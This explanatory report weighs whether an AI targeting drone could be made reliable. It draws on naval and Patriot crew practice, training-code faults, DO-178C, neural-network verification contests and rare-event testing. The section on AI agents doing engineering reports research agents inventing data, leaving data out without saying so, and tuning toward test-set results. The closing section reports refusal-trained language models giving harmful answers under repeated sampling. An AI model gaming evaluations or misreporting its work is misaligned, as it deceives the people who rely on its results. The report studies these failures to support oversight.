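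Captain Galluch, a former destroyer commander, told Scharre that an Aegis ship's officers and senior sailors now begin writing the rules for its automation months before a deployment. The rules can let the computer fire by itself at cruise missiles but require a person to act before it fires at aircraft. When the ship arrives, the crew switches the rules on while a hardware lock cuts power to the weapons, to see whether anything in the area would make the system fire. Only the captain may activate the rules with the weapons powered or delegate that authority, and then only in writing.

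Scharre watched Galluch's team use the fully automatic mode in a simulator. The sailors kept the lock on until Galluch ordered them to release it, and put it back as soon as the missile had launched. Galluch had 18 years' experience before taking command of a ship. The officer who made the decision in the first Patriot shootdown of 2003 was a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training, working with rules that designers had written years before. Scharre wrote in 2018 that there had been no accident like the *Vincennes*'s in nearly thirty years.

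### Dietterich's conclusions for AI

Dietterich draws three conclusions from this research. People and AI should together form a high-reliability organisation, in which the software checks for anomalies and near misses and combines several different models in case one has a serious flaw. Nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. The software should also monitor the people for overconfidence, complacency and similar problems, and have the power to halt operations.

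Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks careful procedures, such as having a person check each alarm, could make this use reliable. But an officer in a firefight has no time for such checks, and Dietterich finds it hard to imagine any organisation that could make face recognition in that officer's body camera safe.

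In his slides, Dietterich states the rule more strictly, saying that nobody should deploy AI "unless we can ensure that the human organization is highly reliable". This wording requires an army to show that it can run the drone safely, whereas the 2018 wording requires a critic to show that the army never could.

The proposal to let software halt operations is better suited to a drone that can fly home than to a ship under missile attack. On the ship, the software that assesses whether the crew is complacent would itself need a very low failure rate.

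### Whether the habits cause safety

The evidence that these habits make organisations safer is weak. Researchers started with organisations that had good safety records and looked for what those organisations had in common. To tell whether the habits prevented accidents, they would also have to count the organisations that had the same habits and still suffered accidents.

The Aegis record is encouraging but short. Even if the old procedures would have led to one such shootdown every thirty years on average, there would be a 37% chance of none in thirty years. According to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), Dietterich came to the subject through Scharre's account of Aegis, so his view is not independent support. Good habits in one part of the Navy did not protect the rest. In 2017 the destroyer *John McCain* hit an oil tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew,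 but later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's three-year review of the Patriot shootdowns, believes high reliability is possible but rare. Aegis crews use their system every day at sea and soon find out how good they are, while Patriot crews spend most of their time watching screens that show little activity. The Army also evaluates Patriot commanders on how many trained crews they have ready, which gives them a reason to keep training easy. Hawley told Scharre that the Army was "too sloppy an organization" for the rigour such systems require. This is one expert's judgement, though he spent years studying the failures.

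*Machine Failing* raises a different objection, that normal-accident theory and high-reliability theory both concentrate on what happens after a military receives its software. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error grew the longer the battery's computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Better crew habits could not have repaired the code. The study recommends letting operators try early versions while developers can still change the design. Its four cases are enough to show that procurement matters, but not how much.

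These habits are harder to maintain in combat, because crews have little time to debate interpretations or investigate near misses. Aegis crews therefore do most of the thinking beforehand. That works less well against an enemy who changes its vehicles' appearance every month, since rules written months earlier may no longer match them. Rapid procurement also limits preparation. The Pentagon aims to adopt new AI models within 30 days of their release, which is less time than an Aegis crew spends preparing its rules for a single deployment.

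### When AI systems do the engineering

AI agents can now do much of a practitioner's work. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reviewed literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with little human help. But a human expert criticised one project for using a small training set with "little justification for size, coverage". Practitioners also tend to neglect this kind of judgement about whether data are adequate.

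Tuning on the test set is more dangerous when an agent can try many versions quickly. Suppose every version of the drone's network raises 10 false alarms per 100,000 civilian vehicles, ten times the limit. If the versions' errors are independent, an agent that tries 200 of them on the same test set has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that passes by luck. With 2,000 versions, the chance is 63%.

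Keeping test results out of an agent's reach is safer than telling it to ignore them. *ASIA* (2026) describes an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems. The agent was forbidden to use test scores, but the scores were recorded where it could see them, and the paper acknowledges that they may have influenced its choices.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. Both sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in their papers. Neither trained on the test data, but both favoured experiments that had scored well on it. Newer systems may behave better. An agent can do tedious checks that people skip, such as comparing every test image with every training image. But if the same model builds the network and reviews the work, it may overlook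 its own mistakes.

### How an outsider can judge a team

Anyone judging a weapon's developers should ask for more than the final report. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in AI-generated research. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

The team's logs should record how many versions it ran on the final test set. Ideally it ran only one, and somebody outside the team held the data until then, as organisers of modelling competitions do. The team should also be able to produce the network's score with the vehicles blanked out, and its results from a place where nobody collected training data. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form in which developers argue in writing that their work is free of each type of leakage. Vague answers are a bad sign, though a careful team can still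 be wrong.

Other signs concern how people work together:

- One named person can trace a wrong decision back through the model to the labels and their source.
- The team can describe a recent near miss and what it changed as a result. If it has recorded no mistakes in a year, it is probably not looking for them.
- Somebody junior has stopped a release and did not suffer for it.
- Soldiers used early versions while the design could still change.
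- The army grades crews on difficult exercises, and not only on how many have finished training.

A team can rehearse answers to these questions, and it is unclear how well good answers predict a low failure rate. The inspector can also run a test that is harder to fake, by filming vehicles at a site the developers have never visited, keeping the pictures secret and running the finished network on them once.

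## Correct code and what can be proved about a neural network

If a drone's network raises too many false alarms at a new site, the fault can be in the program that trained the network, the program that runs it on the drone, or the trained network itself. Engineers can read both programs line by line, test them against a specification and prove some things about them. The network is a long list of weights, and even correct code can produce a bad network, such as the bear detector that relied on snow.

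### Bugs in the training code

A training program may feed images to the network in groups of 64 and skip the last group if it is incomplete. With a file of 1,000 images, it makes 15 full groups and skips the remaining 40 images. This does no harm if the program shuffles the images before each pass, because it then skips different ones each time. But if a programmer forgot the shuffle and the file lists vehicles by type, the same 40 images are skipped on every pass, and they could be all the images of the dark green fire engines that soldiers went out to film. The program still finishes normally, and an auditor who inspects the data set finds the fire engines in it, but the network has the same gap as if nobody had filmed them.

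Faults of this kind are common in real projects. For *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020), Nargiz Humbatova and colleagues analysed 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum posts about three popular deep-learning libraries, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners. Some of the faults they found, such as data in the wrong shape, stop the program at once. Others, such as an unsuitable loss function or a missing preprocessing step, let the program run but make the network perform worse than it should. The team then surveyed 21 other developers and found that, for 13 of the 15 fault categories, at least half of the developers had encountered such a fault. The study does not show how much each fault reduces accuracy.

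Training can also hide a bug, because the weights adapt to it. If the training program swaps red and blue in every image, the network learns from the swapped colours and may do well in every test that uses the same program.

### From the laboratory to the drone

The swap matters once other software prepares the images. If the drone's own program handles colours correctly, the network receives images of red fire engines after being trained on images in which they were blue. Its accuracy falls, again without an error message. Developers can easily catch this by running the same thousand images through both programs and comparing the network's scores.

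The scores will rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers. In the 32-bit format common in training, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the chip works from left to right, and to 1 if it subtracts the large numbers first. Two chips that add the same products in a different order can produce slightly different scores. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a yearly contest for programs that prove properties of networks. The organisers specified the version of the software that ran each network, but still had to tolerate output differences of up to 0.0001. They warn that cases extremely close to a boundary may change sides because of such numerical details.

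Developers often make the differences much larger on purpose through quantisation, which converts each weight to an 8-bit number so that a small chip works faster and uses less power. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Suppose the converted network's scores run from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.0625, and the drone attacks at a score of 5 or more. A bus that scored 4.98 in the laboratory now scores 5, and the drone attacks it. If 20 in 100,000 civilian vehicles score between 4.97 and 5, rounding the final score adds 20 false alarms but lowers accuracy on civilian vehicles by only 0.02 percentage points. Rounding inside the network shifts other scores up or down. The final test therefore has to use the converted network on the drone's own chip.

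### What DO-178C requires of code

Airliners already depend on software whose failure could destroy them. DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how to develop and check such software, and the FAA accepts it as a way to meet its rules. The strictest of its five levels, level A, is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. Developers have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, to find any code that no requirement calls for. Bloomfield and Rushby call the absence of harm from such extra code "innocuity". Their example is a program that needs a few trigonometric functions but installs a whole library.

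Level A tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the drone's release code permits an attack only if the label is "military", the vehicle is inside a marked area, the time limit has not passed and the arming switch is on. Four conditions have 16 combinations, but five tests are enough. All four conditions hold in one test, and a different one fails in each of the other four. If a programmer forgot the time limit, the code would wrongly permit an attack in the test where only that condition fails.

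This measure means little for a network. The program that runs it mostly multiplies and adds in the same way for every image, so a single photograph can execute nearly every line. Full coverage shows that the tests ran the arithmetic, but not that the network labels fire engines correctly. Engineers could not test every combination if they instead treated each neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs, as an on-off decision. Even 300 neurons have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to particular weights.

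Like a certificate under IEC 61508, a level A approval is evidence of careful work, not a measured failure rate. DO-178C is still a good model for everything around the network, including the release code and the program that prepares the images. With learning assurance, EASA is trying to supply what DO-178C lacks for the weights.

### Proofs about ordinary code

Tests check only the situations that somebody tried. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Its best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do with the computer's memory and hardware). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or 23 lines of proof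 per line of code.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code does what its specification describes. The original 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler and a small amount of low-level code were correct. On a drone, such a kernel could prevent a hacked camera program from overwriting the code that releases the weapon, but it could not ensure that the camera program recognises an ambulance.

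AI has since made some kinds of proof much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and the proofs run to 180 million lines.

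EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 test programs that call functions in those libraries. They show that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs don't cover functions that none of the test programs calls, larger inputs, other types of processor or any physical fault that the model leaves out.

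Freedom from crashes is also a weaker property than the one proved for seL4, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable. An image library that swaps red and blue in every picture could still be free of crashes. To rule out that bug, someone would have to specify the correct picture and prove that the library produces it.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because their mistakes do no damage. A small program, the proof checker, rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The argument is strong for invalid proofs, but a valid proof can still be about the wrong property. If an officer enters the wrong coordinates for the permitted area, a model can prove that the drone never fires outside those coordinates, and the checker will accept the proof. People still have to read the property, which is usually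 far shorter than the proof.

### AI-written software in defence

Weapons software increasingly includes AI-generated code. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) cites a study in which about 40% or more of the code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had well-known types of security weakness, and another that found such weaknesses in 24–29% of AI-generated code in public projects. In a 2023 experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one. All three studies concern models that are now several generations old, so they give reason to check AI-generated code but don't show how often it is faulty today.

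Newer models can write demanding technical software. In two months, Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University used Claude to write Vibecheck, a program that proves properties of neural networks. It came second among 13 programs in the 2026 competition and, unlike the winner, was never penalized for a wrong answer.

*Accelerated Mission Software* (DoW, 2026), an instruction from the Department of War, the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, contains the Pentagon's current procedures for AI-assisted software development. The procedures took effect on September 8, 2026. They treat AI-generated code as "unverified input", which must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to any function that is critical to safety or security. Teams must record which models,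 versions and important data sets they used to generate or test software, and developers remain fully accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads this accountability as a sign that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong.

The instruction requires each part of the department to define measurable benchmarks for products that contain AI, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. Each part chooses its own figures, so a drone with a false-alarm rate of one in 100 could comply if its sponsors chose that benchmark. Early research and prototypes are exempt until they enter acquisition or operational use.

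Human review may not keep up with the amount of code. Suppose an AI tool puts a dangerous fault into one change in 200, and reviewers catch 90% of these faults. After 1,000 changes, an average of 0.5 faults remain. If AI lets the team make 10,000 changes in the same time, an average of five remain, even if the reviewers are as careful as before. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The drone's release code is short enough for both proof and human review, and it makes sense to do both, since a proof can rule out a crash that happens on only one input in a trillion, while a reader may notice that the time limit is in the wrong time zone.

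Developers can also keep AI-written programs separate from critical ones. A commentary in War on the Rocks recommends isolated areas on military platforms where new applications can read live mission data but cannot change anything. This limits direct damage, though an operator may still act on a wrong display, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when it confused two aircraft. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a Pentagon guide, warns that code written by AI agents complicates the inventory of a program's components and their origins.

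### A proof about a very small network

Engineers can also prove properties of the trained weights. Consider a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, the brightness of a vehicle's front and rear halves on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *a* − *b*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *b* − *a*)

Each neuron passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, a common design called a ReLU. The network's score is *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the drone labels a vehicle "military" if the score is above 1.5.

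The property to prove is that no vehicle can get this label, whatever its brightness. Mathematically, the score must be at most 1.5 for all *a* and *b* between 0 and 1. Testing cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many such pairs.

The next step is to bound what each layer can produce. The difference *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The score therefore lies between 0 and 2, which leaves the property undecided because 2 is above 1.5. This bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to reach 1 at once, which cannot happen.

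Splitting the problem into two cases removes the difficulty. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, then *h*₂ is 0 and the score is *a* − *b*, which is at most 1. If *a* is smaller than *b*, then *h*₁ is 0 and the score is *b* − *a*, which is also at most 1. Every possible vehicle falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. With a threshold of 0.9, the property would be false, because *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 give a score of 1.

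Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. When *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, *h*₁ is at most (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (*b* − *a* + 1)/2. These two limits add up to exactly 1 because *a* and *b* cancel, which proves the property without splitting. α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2026 competition, combines straight-line bounds like these with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

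### ACAS Xu and the 2026 competition

Much of this work began with ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace its large table of advice. Each takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, passes them through 300 neurons and gives one of five advisories. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked whether the networks had certain properties, such as never advising that there is no conflict when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

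In 2026, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases, either proving the property or finding a counterexample within the limit of 116 seconds per case. α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. The networks satisfied the property in 139 cases, and the programs found counterexamples in the other 47.

Across the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between sets of cases:

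| Networks | Weights | Cases | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

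Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner handled the largest network easily, partly because some of its cases allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers were tiny, but the team that proposed them had removed the cases that a simple method could settle, leaving harder ones. The 94% therefore describes a chosen set of problems and does not predict how often a proof would succeed on a weapon's network. Even VGG-16 is small compared with a general-purpose model. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many.

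Recognizing traffic signs is the task closest to a drone's, and no program proved any of the 45 traffic-sign cases. The winner found counterexamples for 36 of them. These networks are unusual because they store most weights as +1 or −1, so the result may have little bearing on other designs. But storing weights this way saves memory and power, which a small drone also needs to do.

Programs that verify networks can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 entrants received penalties, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early version whose developer blamed a last-minute bug. Many penalties were for counterexamples that failed when the organisers checked them. Those errors are fairly harmless. A false proof is more dangerous, and it is harder to catch because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They accept a claimed proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample.

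The program ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. ACT may have found a better method, but the scoring could hardly have exposed false proofs there, because the people who proposed the cases had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples. ACT was also penalised ten times on other sets. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for every program to produce proofs that can be checked separately, which Kleppmann already assumes in his argument for ordinary code.

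### Why a stable label is not a failure rate

In most of the image cases, the program takes one photograph, allows every pixel to change by a small amount and tries to prove that the network's label stays the same. Researchers call this property local robustness. Proving it does not show that the label is right. If the drone's network labels a school bus "military", a valid proof may show that it gives every slightly altered version of the picture the same label.

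The altered versions are also very close to the original. In the indoor set, the camera could move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A drone flying at 20 metres per second travels that far in half a microsecond, so the proof does not cover its next picture of the same bus. The proof may not cover a sticker or a painted stripe either, because it changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest unchanged.

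To turn proofs into a failure rate, developers would need to know how much of real use they cover. Suppose they have proved that the network gives the right label for every image in some set. Then:

failure rate ≤ share of images in use that fall outside the set

To guarantee at most one failure in 100,000 this way, the set would have to contain at least 99,999 of every 100,000 images the drone encounters. Estimating that share requires a representative sample of real images, so the proof does not remove the need for statistics. For ACAS Xu, engineers can describe whole regions of possible encounters with ranges for five numbers, but nobody has a comparable description of all pictures of civilian vehicles.

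Existing image networks are far from that coverage even on familiar pictures. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks to make such proofs possible and tested each on 10,000 images. The best result was on CIFAR-10, the collection with ten simple classes, when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. That network labelled 83.5% of the images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove the correct label stable for only 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, the best figures were about 58% correct and 35% proved. Ordinary networks label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so training for provable stability greatly reduces accuracy. In a weapon, that reduction could lead to more wrongful engagements on unaltered images.

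These proofs are still useful. Each counterexample gives developers an input to study, and developers can prove properties over a network's whole working range if it has a few well-understood inputs, such as a network that steers the drone. The competition's new format for stating properties allows one property to involve several networks, so developers could use it to look for a limit on how far the 8-bit version's scores can differ from the original's.

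### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about a system's effects on the world, not only its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a chance below 1 in 100,000 that an attack hits a protected vehicle.

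This would close the gap between a stable label and a failure rate if the world model is right. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, not about the physical world, and that for the most serious threats nobody has models or measurements good enough to connect the two. Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar problem in AI that reasons by automated deduction. Engineers can guarantee that its conclusions follow from its premises, but the premises may come from a model that nobody has validated.

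For the drone, the world model would have to include what ambulances look like from above through dust and smoke, and how often crews cover their markings with mud. Supporters of the proposal accept that a world model can be uncertain and expect AI to help build it. Proofs have also become easier to produce, which makes the verifier more plausible than it was in 2024. But the library proofs of October 2026 needed a model only of a processor and an operating system, which people had designed and documented, while the drone's model would have to cover wartime road traffic, which nobody designed.

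The proposal is more practical for the parts of the drone that do not have to recognise anything. Engineers could assume that satellite navigation is never wrong by more than 20 metres, and prove that the release code refuses every target outside the marked area. If an enemy falsifies the signal so that the drone's measured position is wrong by two kilometres, the drone may attack outside the area even though the proof contains no mistake.

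## Searching for rare failures before the system is used

Existing proofs cover too few pictures to give a failure rate for a drone's network, so its developers also have to run it and look for mistakes. The simplest way is random testing: they show the network vehicles in the same mix as the operational profile and count the errors. The result is unbiased, but it takes a very large number of runs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, put the number at roughly:

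1 / (*p* × *ε*²)

Here *p* is the failure rate per run and *ε* is the relative error the developers accept. To measure a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%, they need 10 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10 either way by chance. A drone that passes 200 vehicles an hour would have to fly nonstop for almost six years to pass 10 million, and the developers would have to start again each time they retrained the network.

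Faster methods choose the test cases deliberately. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes testing that tries to find as many failures as possible from testing that estimates how often failures occur in use. A team that finds 50 failures in a week with the first kind of testing knows what to repair, but not whether the drone fails on one vehicle in a thousand or one in a billion.

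### Testing inside a known condition

Suppose the network raises false alarms only when smoke drifts across a vehicle. Smoke affects 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000, and the network mistakes 1% of those for military ones, so the overall false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000. If the developers know that smoke is the cause, they can film only smoky vehicles. The formula then gives 1/(0.01 × 0.01), or 10,000 runs, a thousand times fewer than if they filmed civilian vehicles at random. They multiply the 1% they measure by 1/1,000 to get the overall rate.

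The developers save this testing only if they know to look for smoke. Ten thousand random vehicles include about ten smoky ones, and the network has a 90% chance of getting all of those right. The developers also have to know how common smoke is. If they assume it affects 1 vehicle in 1,000 but it actually affects 1 in 200, the true failure rate is five times their estimate, however many smoky vehicles they filmed.

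Importance sampling is the general form of this method. Developers draw test cases from an altered mix in which failures are more common. They then weight each failure by the probability of that case in real use divided by its probability in the test. If 0.1% of vehicles are smoky in real use but half are smoky in the test, a failure on a smoky vehicle counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 failures, and a failure on a clear one counts as about 2.

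A partly wrong guess about where failures occur can be worse than no guess. Suppose the network also gets 1 in 100,000 clear vehicles wrong, so the true rate is 2 in 100,000, and the developers test 10,000 smoky and 10,000 clear vehicles. About nine times in ten, the network makes no errors on the clear vehicles, and the estimate comes out near 1 in 100,000, half the true rate. Otherwise, it usually gets one clear vehicle wrong, and the large weight on that error raises the estimate to 11 in 100,000. The average over many tests is right, but the developers run the test once and will probably get a figure that is too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

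### Scenario lists and simulators

In a designed scenario test, engineers list dangerous situations, specify the right response to each, stage them on a test range or in a simulator, and fix whatever fails. The tests are easy to repeat after every change. O'Kelly and colleagues note that fixed lists of tests, such as the European crash-test programme's, worked well for seat belts and airbags but are less effective for complex software. A list contains only situations that somebody thought of, and developers who know it can tune a network until it passes.

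A simulator can generate variations that nobody listed. O'Kelly and colleagues recreated about two kilometres of a California motorway, trained simulated drivers on recordings of real traffic there, and placed a self-driving program among five of them. After each round, an algorithm picked the most dangerous 1% of runs and shifted the cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those in these runs. The resulting traffic boxed the self-driving car in, and the cars behind it went 20% faster. The team used this altered traffic for the final runs and weighted the results to correct for the changes.

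The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary traffic. For the rarest events in one comparison, 100,000 altered runs gave an estimate of 2.0 ± 0.9 per 100,000. The same number of ordinary runs gave 2.0 ± 1.4, and 1.3 million ordinary runs gave 1.2 ± 0.3. The gain is modest, and the comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs that the algorithm used to learn where to search. Simulations with camera images took about 15 times as long as those without. The researchers defined danger by time to collision, measured from the centre of the car. This made sideswipes look closer than head-on or rear-end crashes, so the search produced many of them.

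*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) alters the behaviour of only one nearby vehicle and lets the rest of the traffic behave naturally. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at every moment, so changing fewer choices helps keep the run's weight from becoming extremely large or small.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes subset simulation, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The drone's developers could take 4,500 civilian vehicles, keep the 450 that the network scores highest as "military", make 4,500 variations that score at least as high as the lowest of those 450, and repeat. If five steps reach the score at which the drone attacks, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the ideal case, these 22,500 pictures give the same accuracy as 10 million random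 ones. But the method can miss failures that do not build up gradually, such as a bus that scores low until a particular stripe appears on its roof.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. In the method described in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), developers connect the system to a simulator and specify what can disturb it at each moment, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and how probable each disturbance is. A learning algorithm then chooses the disturbances. It gains points for causing a failure and loses points for using improbable disturbances or ending a run far from a failure. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with the most probable disturbances it can.

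Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision, within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. They also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In several of these, all three aircraft received the same climb rate, so they never separated vertically. The ACAS X team already knew about this rare fault and was addressing it.

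The 18% is not a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a near collision and the algorithm then tried to cause one. In about six million simulated encounters without such a search, a later version of ACAS X had 1.7 near collisions per 10,000 encounters. The other 82 encounters do not prove safety either, because the algorithm may have missed a possible failure.

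*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren and Corso, 2020) argues that knowing the most likely failure limits how likely any other can be. This limit applies to each path to failure, not to the total probability of failure. If the most likely path has a probability of 1 in a billion and 10,000 others are almost as likely, the total is about 1 in 100,000. The limit also holds only if the search found the most likely path.

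Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing can also waste effort, because it tends to return crashes that the car could not have avoided and to repeat the same kind of crash. They got more varied failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search.

Most of this work used simple research software, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while an algorithm added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared three ways of choosing the errors: at random, with adaptive stress testing, and with a diffusion model, a type of generative model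 that they trained to produce many different dangerous error patterns.

| Method | Training | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision, without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | None | 2,000 (26 hours) | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 runs (9 hours) | 300 (5.5 hours) | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 1,000 runs (13 hours) | 300 (3.9 hours) | 3.1% | $0.52 |

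Adaptive stress testing used far less compute per collision, but its collisions tended to follow one pattern and required errors that were much less likely. The diffusion model's errors were about as likely as those in random runs. They caused nine collisions. The truck could not have braked in time to avoid four of them, and the other five resulted from planner mistakes that developers can fix.

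For the drone, the disturbances could be dust, blur, shadows and changes of angle. The search might take just as little computing, but a person would have to check whether the altered picture in each failure still shows a plausible civilian vehicle.

### From the simulator to the field

Any mistake in a simulator carries over into the search results. In the ACAS X study, the simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed an instruction after a fixed delay, which makes the system look safer than it is. But the simulator also left out the early alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres that caused near collisions are rarer in reality than in the simulation.

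More detailed simulators take longer to search. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for failures in a simpler simulator first and then adapt them to a detailed one. This saves computing time but can miss failures that arise only from details the simpler simulator lacks. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) adds that searches often scale poorly when many vehicles interact, and that methods for estimating rare events commonly rely on simplified models, which can make the simulation less realistic.

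Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement would permit, rather than measuring those of a real sensor. They reasoned that a truck whose sensor meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is sensible as long as the requirement describes the errors fully. However, their model draws the error at each moment independently, and a dirty lens or a badly mounted camera could shift every measurement in the same direction.

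O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimate of accident probability is meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, but point out that even an inaccurate model can help find dangerous situations. Simulation is therefore more reliable for finding possible failures than for estimating how often they will occur. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that those rates match real outcomes.

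The drone's developers can check their simulator's predictions for smoke with a small real-world test. If it predicts that the network misclassifies 1% of civilian vehicles in smoke, they can film 1,000 real ones and expect about ten errors. Thirty errors would suggest that the real rate is about three times the simulated one. The check works because failures are common in smoke. If the simulator predicts one error in a million for vehicles in clear air, a test of 1,000 real ones will probably show no errors even if the true rate is a hundred times higher.

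### Rare outputs of language models

Language models are convenient for studying rare failures because they can answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

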